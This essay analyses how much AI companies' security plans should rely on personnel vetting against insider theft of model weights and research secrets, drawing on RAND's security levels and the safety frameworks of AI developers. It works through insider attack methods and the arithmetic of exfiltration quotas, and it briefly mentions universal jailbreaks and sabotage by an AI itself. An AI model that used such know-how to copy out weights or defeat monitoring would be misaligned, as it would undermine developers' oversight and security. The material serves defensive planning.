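# How much AI companies' security plans should rely on personnel vetting against insider theft

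## What personnel vetting checks and what it means to credit it

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's limits. An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who could use it to do harm, for example by copying the weights without breaking in. Insider risk combines the chance that insiders cause harm with the size of that harm. A common response is personnel vetting, which means checking whether a person is trustworthy enough for access, before hiring and sometimes again later.

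An AI company must decide who may access the weights and how much a clean check on one person should reassure everyone else. A clean result might justify wider access and fewer approvals, or very little beyond the hire itself. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) describe personnel security, the field that ought to settle this question, as immature compared with cyber security, with many practices that rest on limited evidence. Martin once headed Britain's centre for protecting national infrastructure, so he is criticising his own field.

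### What a background check and a clearance cover

An ordinary employer's background check relies mostly on records. According to Martin and Mercer, it normally confirms the applicant's identity from documents, searches official records for past crimes, and checks whether the applicant was honest about their education and work history. Some employers also look for serious financial or psychological vulnerabilities, or for known ties to hostile groups.

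US law gives employers more freedom to ask about a person's background than to act on the answers. Under joint guidance from the EEOC and FTC, the federal agencies for employment discrimination and consumer protection, an employer may look into work history, education, criminal record, finances and social media use, with restrictions on medical and genetic information. An employer that buys reports from a background-check company must first give the person a separate written notice and get written permission. If it wants new reports throughout the person's employment, it must say so clearly when it asks for permission. It may not choose whom to check by race, religion or national origin. Even a uniform rule against certain criminal records can be unlawful if it disadvantages one such group much more than others and does not accurately predict who will be a responsible, reliable or safe employee.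 Predictive validity, or how well a screening result forecasts later conduct, is therefore partly a legal matter for a private company.

A security clearance is a government decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes up to six steps: a conditional job offer with sponsorship, a detailed questionnaire, a first screening, a background investigation, adjudication, and enrolment in continuous vetting. A federal agency has to sponsor applicants before the process can start, and their duties have to require classified information, so an AI company cannot simply buy clearances for its staff. The first screening covers credit, identity, citizenship and federal law-enforcement databases. An investigator then verifies the questionnaire, collects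 records and, for the more sensitive positions, interviews the applicant and contacts references.

A clearance differs most from a private check in how the findings are judged. A trained official weighs the file against the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) of the Security Executive Agent, a role held by the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines cover thirteen areas of concern, including foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. The official considers both favourable and unfavourable facts and resolves any doubt in favour of national security. A private employer is under nearly the opposite pressure, because it may have to defend an exclusion as job-related. The Security Executive Agent also concedes that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. A clearance therefore means that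 investigators found no disqualifying sign, or found one and the adjudicator accepted the risk.

Checks continue after the decision. Walsh and colleagues describe continuous vetting as an automated system that regularly searches for signs of terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and crime, and checks credit records, public records and anything else the agency adds. Cleared people must also report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations, no longer reinvestigates contractors' cleared staff on a fixed cycle. Instead, its *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires a new questionnaire every five years at every level of clearance, as its *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* already did.

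Even a cleared person cannot see everything. Access requires eligibility, the agency's grant of the clearance, and a validated need to know the specific information. Because government practice combines vetting with limits on access, a good record among cleared staff would be evidence for the combination and would not show how much the vetting achieved by itself.

### Three kinds of harmful insider

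Most people with access never misuse it, but the word "insider" has not always distinguished them from those who do. Martin and Mercer (2025) note in *I'm Sorry Dave*, an earlier version of their article, that Britain's authority for personnel security long used the word only for people who exploited their access or intended to. In 2023 it extended the word to everyone who has, or once had, authorised access. The wider definition suits a company that must write its rules before it knows who is dangerous. How much a hiring check can do about the harmful minority depends on whether and when they form an intention to do harm.

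An infiltrator takes the job to do harm. Because the intention exists before hiring, it may have left traces that a hiring check can find, such as a false identity, an invented degree or a known tie to a foreign intelligence service. The check can still miss an infiltrator if the service chooses a candidate with a real name, a real degree and no record.

A turned insider joins in good faith and becomes harmful later. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes people who want to get even over a missed promotion, a lost bonus or a dismissal, and others who steal proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers. Criminals or foreign agents may also recruit an employee who had no plan to do harm. Turned insiders have no harmful intention to discover when they are hired, so the company can only guess who is more likely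 to turn from any debts, dishonesty or earlier misconduct the check finds. Martin and Mercer report that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of who will turn.

An insider who is tricked into handing over a password or blackmailed into helping does not want to do harm. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI has warned staff in training sessions about strangers who strike up a friendship at a playground, offer money or attempt seduction. A hiring check can look for leverage that an outsider might use. The clearance guidelines, for instance, direct adjudicators to consider foreign relatives, foreign property and conduct abroad that could expose a person to pressure. The check offers less protection against deception, because an honest person with a spotless record can still believe a convincing lie.

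These kinds overlap, since an employee who began by taking money may carry on under threat. But the distinction matters for what vetting at hiring can achieve. Martin and Mercer conclude from known cases that most harmful insiders became active after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common, so vetting at hiring cannot directly detect much of the problem. They also warn that capable insiders work covertly and that the best may never be discovered, so trained infiltrators could be scarce among known cases because they are good at avoiding detection. Martin and Mercer rank insiders directed by a hostile state or an organised crime group as the most damaging, and such a person might be an infiltrator or an employee of ten years' standing.

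### How vetting could lower the risk

The simplest way vetting can prevent harm is by exclusion. The company rejects an applicant, or an agency refuses a clearance, and someone who would have done harm never gets access. This works only to the extent that the check can tell harmful people from harmless ones. When it flags a harmless person (a false positive), the company loses a worker without becoming more secure.

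Vetting may also deter people from applying. An applicant with a forged degree, for example, may prefer an employer that does not verify degrees. Martin and Mercer count this among the aims of deterrence, but companies have no record of the people it deters, so they can easily claim the effect but would struggle to measure it. An organised adversary may not give up when vetting blocks its candidate. Martin and Mercer call personnel security an arms race, and a foreign intelligence service that cannot place its own candidate may instead approach someone who already works at the company.

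Among current staff, deterrence depends on potential wrongdoers believing they might be caught. A check that ended five years ago gives them little reason to believe this. Repeated checks give them somewhat more, but an engineer can work out that records of debt, travel and arrests would not reveal a copied file.

Later checks have a more direct use because they can prompt a review. An arrest or a sudden debt produces an alert, someone looks into it, and the employer reduces the person's access or offers help before any harm occurs. This route has the best chance of reaching a turned insider or an employee under growing pressure, but it depends on somebody acting in time. Executive Gov, a news site on US government contracting, reports that about 948,000 industry employees are in continuous vetting, that unresolved alerts have kept some of them from moving to new positions, and that DCSA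 has had difficulty contacting some of the people the alerts concern. A private company that checks only at hiring does not have this route.

### Controls on what people can do

*Building a comprehensive insider threat defense program* (2026), an opinion article, treats criminal-record and reference checks as necessary but no longer sufficient. The Security Executive Agent, by contrast, holds that no amount of oversight or procedure can replace the integrity of the person with access. This is partly right, because every technical control has administrators, some of whom can switch it off. But it is a premise of the clearance system, not a finding about how often integrity fails. The measures below limit or monitor what people do, whatever their character.

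Access minimisation means reducing how many people can reach an asset and what each of them can do with it. For example, a researcher might run experiments on a model through an interface that never exposes the weight files. If fifty people can copy the weights instead of a thousand, an attacker has fewer people to recruit, trick or threaten. Access tends to grow back because employees change roles and keep their old permissions, which security staff call privilege creep, and Martin and Mercer caution that a determined insider can usually find a way round access controls. The limits also have to fit the asset. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*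 carries OpenAI's reply that its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. Both accounts could be true, since a company can tightly restrict access to its weights while letting many employees see its research ideas.

Multi-party control requires at least two people to approve or be present for a sensitive action. For example, a second employee must review and approve the request before anyone moves weights out of protected storage. This works the same way against an infiltrator, a turned insider and one acting out of fear, because none of them can complete the action alone. It fails if an administrator can reach the files without approval, or if the second person approves requests without reading them, is deceived by the same false story as the first, or is an accomplice. CISA's account of collusive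 threats includes outsiders who recruit several insiders at once.

Monitoring covers both people and systems. Martin and Mercer mention confidential channels through which colleagues can raise concerns, software that flags unusual behaviour on a network, and data-loss-prevention tools, which look for improper transfers. An alert that arrives after the weights have been copied out may identify the thief but does not recover the copy, so monitoring prevents theft only if it can hold a transfer while someone reviews it. Monitoring that cannot do this may still deter theft, and more credibly than a background check, because it observes the act a thief would have to perform. However, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that the workforce is loyal. Martin and Mercer observe that organisations tend to assume they face no insider risk when they have detected no insiders.

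### What it means to credit a measure

Credit is the share of risk reduction that a security plan attributes to one measure, given the other measures in place. As an invented example, suppose insiders make 100 attempts to steal weights. Vetting alone would prevent 60 of them, and two-person approval alone would also prevent 60.

- Adding what each prevents: 60 + 60 = 120 thefts prevented, out of 100.
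- Multiplying what each lets through: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 16 thefts succeed.

The sum is impossible because it counts every theft that both measures would have prevented twice. The product removes the double counting, but it is right only if the measures fail independently, meaning that an insider who gets past vetting is no more likely than other insiders to get past the second approver. The share of thefts that succeed is the share that vetting misses multiplied by the share *of those* that approval also misses, and this second share stays at 0.4 only if the measures are independent.

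There are good reasons to doubt that the two measures fail independently. A foreign service able to prepare a candidate for vetting may also be able to recruit the colleague who approves requests. An approver who knows that a colleague holds a clearance may check that colleague's requests less carefully. If the same 40 attempts defeat both measures, 40 thefts succeed, as many as with approval alone. But if vetting happens to remove the people most skilled at persuading an approver, fewer than 16 succeed.

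If the two measures fail independently and the approval rule is already in place, vetting cuts successful thefts from 40 to 16. It can then be credited with 24 of the 84 thefts prevented, a little under a third. A company that introduced vetting first would have seen it prevent 60, and might still credit it with 60 long after adding the approval rule. If the same 40 attempts get past both measures, vetting gets no credit beyond what the approval rule already prevents, even though it would prevent 60 thefts in a company with no other measure.

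## RAND's security levels for model weights and research secrets

How much a company should rely on vetting depends on its other security measures, so it has to settle those first. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a set of measures for each of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which some AI companies have since adopted in their own policies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels from weights to research secrets, meaning the techniques and know-how used to build a model.

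### From attackers to levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, then matched one security level to each class. The table shortens the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
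| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 covers both insiders and crime syndicates because RAND judged that robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The insider it covers is a disgruntled employee acting alone. An insider who works for a foreign intelligence service is backed by the kind of operation that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. A company at SL3 therefore cannot claim to have dealt with state-directed insiders, whom Martin and Mercer rank as the most damaging.

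To decide what each level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to armed break-ins. Experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the vector it blocks scored above 1 for that level's attackers, and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts.

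Five of the vectors work mainly through people. In two of them the attacker gains a hold over the company as a whole, for example through an investment, or its own leaders agree to give access. The other three concern individual employees:

- **Bribes and cooperation.** The attacker pays or persuades an employee to help, and need not reveal who is asking. RAND points out that a spy can invent an identity to suit the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI progress should slow down might hear from a supposed ally with a plan to slow it. A background check would have found nothing wrong with this employee.
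- **Extortion.** The attacker threatens the employee or their family. Often the attacker first creates the leverage by asking for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threatens to report it.
- **Candidate placement.** The attacker trains someone before they apply for the job. This is expensive, but RAND notes that many organisations filter candidates by similar criteria, so a state can prepare an agent long before it picks a target and adjust little for each employer. A predictable check is one that an agent can rehearse for.

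The experts gave widely varying answers on how feasible these human methods are, as they did for physical break-ins and supply-chain attacks. But they agreed that insiders in general are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. The interviews covered 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats, and most interviewees commented on only a minority of the vectors. Their agreement is a good reason to plan for insiders, but it doesn't measure how often insiders attack or how well any countermeasure works.

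### What changes at SL3

RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, so a company can reach that level without planning for them. RAND still warns that they are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2. The level does include security training for staff, fake phishing emails to test them, and monitoring software on their devices. But the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, and neither SL1 nor SL2 includes a background check.

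RAND first calls for vetting at SL3, where it asks for background checks on all employees and "extensive screening" every six months of anyone with access to the weights or to sensitive systems. This is far more frequent than the questionnaire cleared contractors complete every five years, but RAND neither defines extensive screening nor gives a reason for the six-month interval. One company could rerun a criminal-record search twice a year while another interviewed its staff about debts and foreign contacts, and both could claim to comply. The first company should not get credit for the second's screening just because both claim to meet the same requirement.

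The screening is part of a wider insider threat programme, in which employees learn what to report and sign statements about the consequences of a breach. To support the emphasis on reporting, RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of exfiltrating data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This suggests that colleagues can see things a records check would miss. But in most of these cases nobody had noticed anything, and convictions do not measure how many harmless employees behave in equally worrying ways.

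RAND is much more specific about access. Anyone may use a model in the ordinary way, by sending it text and receiving text back. For more flexible kinds of access, SL3 sets three limits:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

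No outside service may have access. Employees have to renew their permissions periodically, which works against privilege creep.

Even the people within these limits cannot read the weight files directly and save them elsewhere. RAND offers three kinds of restricted interface. In the first, researchers use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. A function that returns a single weight may look harmless, for example, but an engineer could copy the whole model by repeating it for every weight. In the second, researchers can run any code on a secure server, but only a small amount of data can leave it. In the third, researchers can see anything on an isolated network, but the machine has no outside connection and nobody may bring storage devices into the room or take them out. This protects the weights because a person can carry out very little in memory or on paper.

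Multi-party control protects these restrictions. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule through an emergency override, another route to the files or a known bug. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, even if this causes a significant delay. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights, so none of the 20 people permitted to make copies can make one alone.

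The company also monitors use of the weights and tells its employees that it does, to deter them. Staff inspect a sample of the traffic, and software checks for anomalies such as a jump in the amount of data leaving. RAND also includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it, but reports that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

To test these defences at SL3, the company hires an outside team to attack its systems and gives the team employee credentials, so that it can try what an insider would try. The exercise assumes that vetting has failed. If the team still cannot get the weights out, the company has direct evidence that its interfaces and approval rules work. No SL3 measure provides comparable evidence that the screening works.

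### How long copying would take

The restriction on output shows most clearly how a control can replace trust in a person. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB of output a month. Some leading models already took up 1 TB (1,000 GB) at the time, so a researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy one of them.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and that in models built from many specialised parts, about a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, combining the two reductions would shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the actual file size, and preferably to assume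 even less.

Several thieves can also pool their quotas. RAND proposes a hard cap, for example 50, on the number of accounts with a quota. The table shows how long it takes to copy a 1 TB model at 1 GB a month per person.

| People colluding | Whole model (1,000 GB) | Useful tenth (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 years | 8 years 4 months |
| 5 | 16 years 8 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 50 | 1 year 8 months | 2 months |

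The quota works very well against one dishonest researcher, because the model would be eight years old by the time the copy was complete, and probably worth little. It works even if the company knows nothing about the researcher's debts, loyalties or foreign relatives. The alarming result for 50 people would more realistically come from an intruder who had taken over all 50 accounts than from a conspiracy among every quota holder, which is hard to imagine. Vetting would not stop the intruder, because the account holders would be innocent.

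The size of an output limit matters as much as having one. As another example, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Fifty quotas of 1 GB a month add up to 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of a 1 TB model. A company that adopted the quotas and the cap on accounts, but no overall ceiling, would therefore have a limit sixty times looser than RAND's alternative. Output limits would also protect less if much smaller models became dangerous, and RAND accepts that they might then stop being workable.

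The company must still trust some people, but different ones. Two people acting together could approve a code change that removes the quota, and the security reviewer would then have to catch them. People on the isolated network have no quota, so the company depends on the guards who search them at the door. A company with limited resources for vetting would therefore gain more from closely vetting administrators, code approvers and guards than from vetting every researcher with a quota. RAND's six-monthly screening does not make this distinction and covers everyone with access to the weights or to sensitive systems.

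RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits of this kind. Some thought they would be extremely useful for prevention and hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. The arithmetic supports the first group's view that the limits are useful against theft, but only theft by one person through the restricted interface. It doesn't show how much research would suffer or whether a thief would find another route.

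### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND asks for considerably more vetting at SL4. Everyone with access to the company's internal network or code must be covered by a programme that meets the US National Insider Threat Policy, which the government requires for handling classified data. People with direct access to the weights must be covered by a stricter programme, modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, the US scheme for certifying people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND says this would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also extends vetting to investors, who might otherwise press the company to weaken its security. The company tells employees how to contact outside bodies such as the FBI about suspicious access, in case a senior official is involved.

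SL4 also introduces occasional integrity tests for employees. RAND acknowledges that their "predictive reliability" is unclear but recommends them because at least some forms of testing have deterred misconduct. On this reasoning, a company could expect the tests to discourage some employees from misconduct, but could not treat a pass as a sign of trustworthiness. RAND comes no closer than this to discussing the predictive validity of any personnel measure.

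The technical controls change more fundamentally between SL3 and SL4. SL3 limits output on only some of the interfaces to the weights. SL4 uses hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit the total data leaving the protected system, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, so copying all of it would take twenty years and copying a tenth would take two. Recruiting more insiders would not shorten these times, because they would all share the same limit. RAND cautions that the right limit needs more research.

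SL4 also makes it harder for two colluding employees to succeed. Changes to the interface code take effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours, so that other people can see and block them. Neither one person nor a pair can physically reach the protected system without further approval. With both measures, the company no longer relies on at least one of any two vetted employees being honest.

The only new personnel measure at SL5 is security guards and counterintelligence support for executives and people who handle sensitive material, which makes them harder to threaten or extort. RAND adds no further screening. It asks for systems that hold the weights to have protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, but it does not list clearances among the personnel measures. Later proposals for AI companies try to fill that gap.

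Most of the extra protection at SL5 comes from isolation and supervision. Nobody may work with the system alone, however trusted they are. Several people must review and approve any data that leaves the isolated network, and no more than 50 GB may leave each month. For models in commercial use, RAND recommends sealed hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but has no function for releasing its weights. It considers this far more robust than its other suggestions, partly because no individual or group could access the weights except through a few predetermined operations. But RAND knew of no such device, and in 2024 it judged that no company could yet achieve SL5.

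### The measures RAND calls critical

RAND considers it critical, in protecting against insiders, to reduce the number of people with authorised access and to harden the interfaces so that these people cannot take the weights out. It also calls defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, a foundational requirement. SL3 includes vetting, but RAND does not list it among these priorities.

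RAND's levels can't be turned into a percentage for how much a security plan should rely on vetting, because RAND assigns no numerical credit to any measure. It also reports that the experts agreed more on what each level should include than on which measures contribute most to security. A company that meets SL3 has followed expert advice on which measures to combine, but it cannot infer from that what would happen if it doubled its screening and let twice as many people copy the weights. RAND does warn that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

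RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It counts something as an independent layer only if the security team believes it would keep the weights safe after every other layer had failed. It is hard to see how vetting could meet this definition, because if all the access controls failed, any employee who had passed the background checks could walk away with the weights. The company must also test each layer separately, which is harder for vetting. A skilled team can attack an interface within weeks, whereas a mistake in vetting may come to light years later or never. RAND does not discuss whether vetting could count as a layer, but under its definition a company should hesitate to treat vetting as one by multiplying its failure rate with those of the other layers.

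RAND observes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or gain control of an employee's device. This is true of limits on access, such as quotas, approval rules and small access lists, but not of vetting, because a background check on an employee offers no protection against someone who has stolen that employee's password.

The experts disagreed over how far a company should cut the access list. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, because they let researchers do much of their work without being able to read the weights. SL3's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are therefore a judgement between opposing views, and RAND has no data to show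 that 20 is safe and 40 is not. Reducing access is easier to defend than any specific limit, since any cut leaves an outsider fewer people to approach.

### Research secrets in people's heads

These measures work best for something large that stays in one place. RAND focused on weights partly for that reason, and noted that a model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember and take with them. In a report RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address the harder problem of protecting "algorithmic insights", their term for techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights may exist in code, documents and chat messages, as well as in the memories of the people who worked on them.

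Output limits protect research secrets far less than they protect weights. A ten-minute explanation of a training method is perhaps 1,500 words, or about 9 KB of text. A quota of 1 GB a month would delay the theft of weights for decades but allow more than 100,000 such explanations out each month. In practice, the thief would not use the company's network at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an insight that was transformative and compact. Participants in their workshop said that such ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

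The researchers kept the nine categories of attack but expanded the list of vectors to 44. The additions include former employees, who take their knowledge with them, and elicitation, in which a skilled questioner draws information out of someone who does not realise what is happening. The participants rated exploiting former employees as feasible even for amateurs, and they regarded human intelligence as the most serious category of threat. These ratings too are informed opinion, from 20 people, three of them with expertise in human intelligence attacks, and not a record of how secrets have leaked.

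Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which applies access minimisation to knowledge. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which build on the levels for weights. At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At ISL4, separate encryption keys divide the compartments, and nobody may open the most sensitive material alone. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. A spy who gets a job then learns about only one area of research.

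This defence is weaker than the corresponding one for weights. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that strict separation is particularly hard for AI research. An AI coding assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may also undo the separation by suggesting a secret technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it. Within a compartment, two-person approval can control who opens a document but not what a reader later tells other people.

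Vetting and supervision become stricter as the levels rise. ISL3 adds background screening of new employees in relevant roles to the checks that already apply at SL3. At ISL4, employees with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. Staff also need approval for foreign travel, and a security team looks for unusual patterns in their movements, meetings and communications. ISL5 restricts certain insights to people with a clearance or an equivalent check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a more direct defence against planted spies than compartments, "though still imperfect".

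There is a sound argument that vetting deserves a larger share of the credit for protecting research secrets than for protecting weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that vetting would prevent 20 of every 100 insider attempts at either kind of theft, and that it fails independently of the other controls. If the other controls stop 90 of 100 attempts to steal weights, vetting prevents 2 of the remaining 10, or about 2 percent of the 92 thefts prevented. If they stop only 30 of 100 attempts to steal secrets, vetting prevents 14 of the remaining 70, or about 32 percent of the 44 thefts prevented. Vetting is equally effective in both cases, but its share is larger for secrets because the other controls stop fewer attempts. Even with vetting, 56 attempts to steal secrets succeed, compared with 8 for weights.

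The example overstates how much vetting helps, because it assumes that the same kinds of people cause both losses. Knowledge also leaks through employees who intend no harm, such as a researcher who reveals too much when answering questions at a conference. Training can help them recognise when someone is trying to draw information out of them, and compartments limit what they could reveal.

Former employees further weaken the case for relying on vetting, because they still remember secrets after the company cancels their passwords. If a fifth of a 100-person team left and was replaced each year, after three years up to 60 former members would know some of the company's secrets, and the company would no longer be screening any of them. Some might use what they know in a better job at a competitor, perhaps without recognising it as secret. Vetting at hiring would have to predict that decision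 years ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend exit procedures and confidentiality agreements to reduce this risk. Some insights lose their value within weeks or months as other researchers catch up, but others stay valuable for years.

For research secrets, companies have more reason to rely on vetting against planted spies and employees willing to sell what they know, but little reason to rely on it against employees who are coaxed into revealing secrets or who leave with what they know. A company might reasonably do more thorough investigations of the few people who understand several of its most important methods than of a researcher who can take 1 GB a month from the weights server. It would still need evidence that the investigations can distinguish future spies from loyal employees, and neither RAND report provides any.

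## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to on insiders

RAND can only advise AI companies, and each company decides for itself which insiders its security has to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish much of their thinking in safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model would need if it had certain dangerous abilities. To see how far a framework relies on vetting, a reader has to know which insiders the company plans for, which it leaves out, how it checks staff, and how it limits and monitors their access.

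### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ranks its protections on a scale called AI Safety Levels (ASL). In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, for the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The security part of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights.

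What "most attackers" covers depends on who counts as an attacker, and Anthropic changed that in the same month. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. After the change, the scope no longer included an expert engineer who steals the weights for personal profit, with no state involved, or a junior employee with no special skill whom a foreign service is blackmailing. Employees in general stayed on the list of attackers in scope, and Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk".

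Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons danger it feared involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It also argued that the employees capable of stealing a model might be too few to affect the risk significantly. For models that can speed up AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

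The argument about jailbreaks is incomplete because a single thief could publish the weights, giving anyone with suitable computers a model without safeguards. Anthropic aims to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but it cannot recall published weights.

The small number of employees who could steal the weights is not very reassuring either, because it lowers the chance of a theft but not the damage. At a hypothetical company where 50 employees could steal the weights and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be nearly 5 percent. A programme against weight theft would most need to cover those few employees.

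Anthropic argues that theft by the insiders it excluded would add little to the danger from the models it had in mind, not that vetting already deals with those insiders. Its judgement about the added danger could become wrong as models improve.

### What an exclusion does to a security claim

Suppose, again with invented figures, that insiders make 100 attempts to steal a company's weights, 80 by insiders its standard covers and 20 by insiders it excludes. The company stops 72 of the 80 and truthfully reports that it stops 90 percent of the attempts its standard covers. It could have stopped anywhere from 72 to 92 of all 100 attempts, because the 90 percent figure doesn't include the other 20.

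Vetting may have kept out some of the people behind the other 20 attempts, but the company has not claimed this, so a security plan cannot cite the company's standard as evidence that vetting stopped them. Counting attempts also understates the gap if the excluded insiders work for a hostile state, because such insiders are among the most damaging.

Anthropic still has some protection against the people it excludes. Its ASL-3 measures include two-party authorisation, limits on how much data can leave its systems, and control over the software on employees' devices, and an engineer working for a foreign service would face all of them. But Anthropic presents these measures as protection against attackers without state backing. It has not promised that they would hold if, for example, a foreign service recruited both of the people who have to approve a request.

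The exclusion at least lets outsiders see what the claim doesn't cover. A company that promises to "address insider threats" without saying which ones may be committing to less, even if its promise sounds more ambitious.

### Anthropic's current plans

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The exclusion of insiders now appears only in the changelog, though the main text does not withdraw it. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the exclusion remains relevant to what those protections were designed to achieve.

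Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are far stricter. They apply in full once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require compartmentalized access, controls or monitoring that also apply to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Background checks could not support this argument, because it assumes the insider is malicious.

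Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. The gap is clearest for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure these models roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is designed to stop leading state groups, but its own plan is for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it had excluded state-compromised insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may justify continuing to develop models, but it does not reduce the risk from a recruited employee.

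On access, Anthropic's most detailed public list dates from October 2024, when Anthropic described the security controls it planned for ASL-3. The list was not binding, although many of the controls already existed. It included:

- research tools that give staff no direct access to the weights;
- approval by several people and mandatory code review, so that nobody keeps standing high-level access to the weights;
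- temporary access, for which an employee needs a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware security device;
- automated and manual monitoring of access to the weights, along with fake weights as decoys;
- an insider threat programme that encourages staff to report risks, and simulated insider attacks to test the defences.

None of the seventeen headings in the full list calls for background checks on employees, though one calls for buying their devices from vetted manufacturers. Anthropic does mention "multiple clearance levels", meaning its own tiers of access, not government security clearances. It has since tightened access to its unredacted reports on the risks of its models. Until July 2026 it had to share them with all "regular-clearance" staff, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some of the information might be sensitive enough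 to need stricter compartments, especially as the company grows.

Anthropic's next large step is monitoring. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, the company aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The records would cover employees recruited by a state as well as those acting alone, but someone would still have to act on a warning in time.

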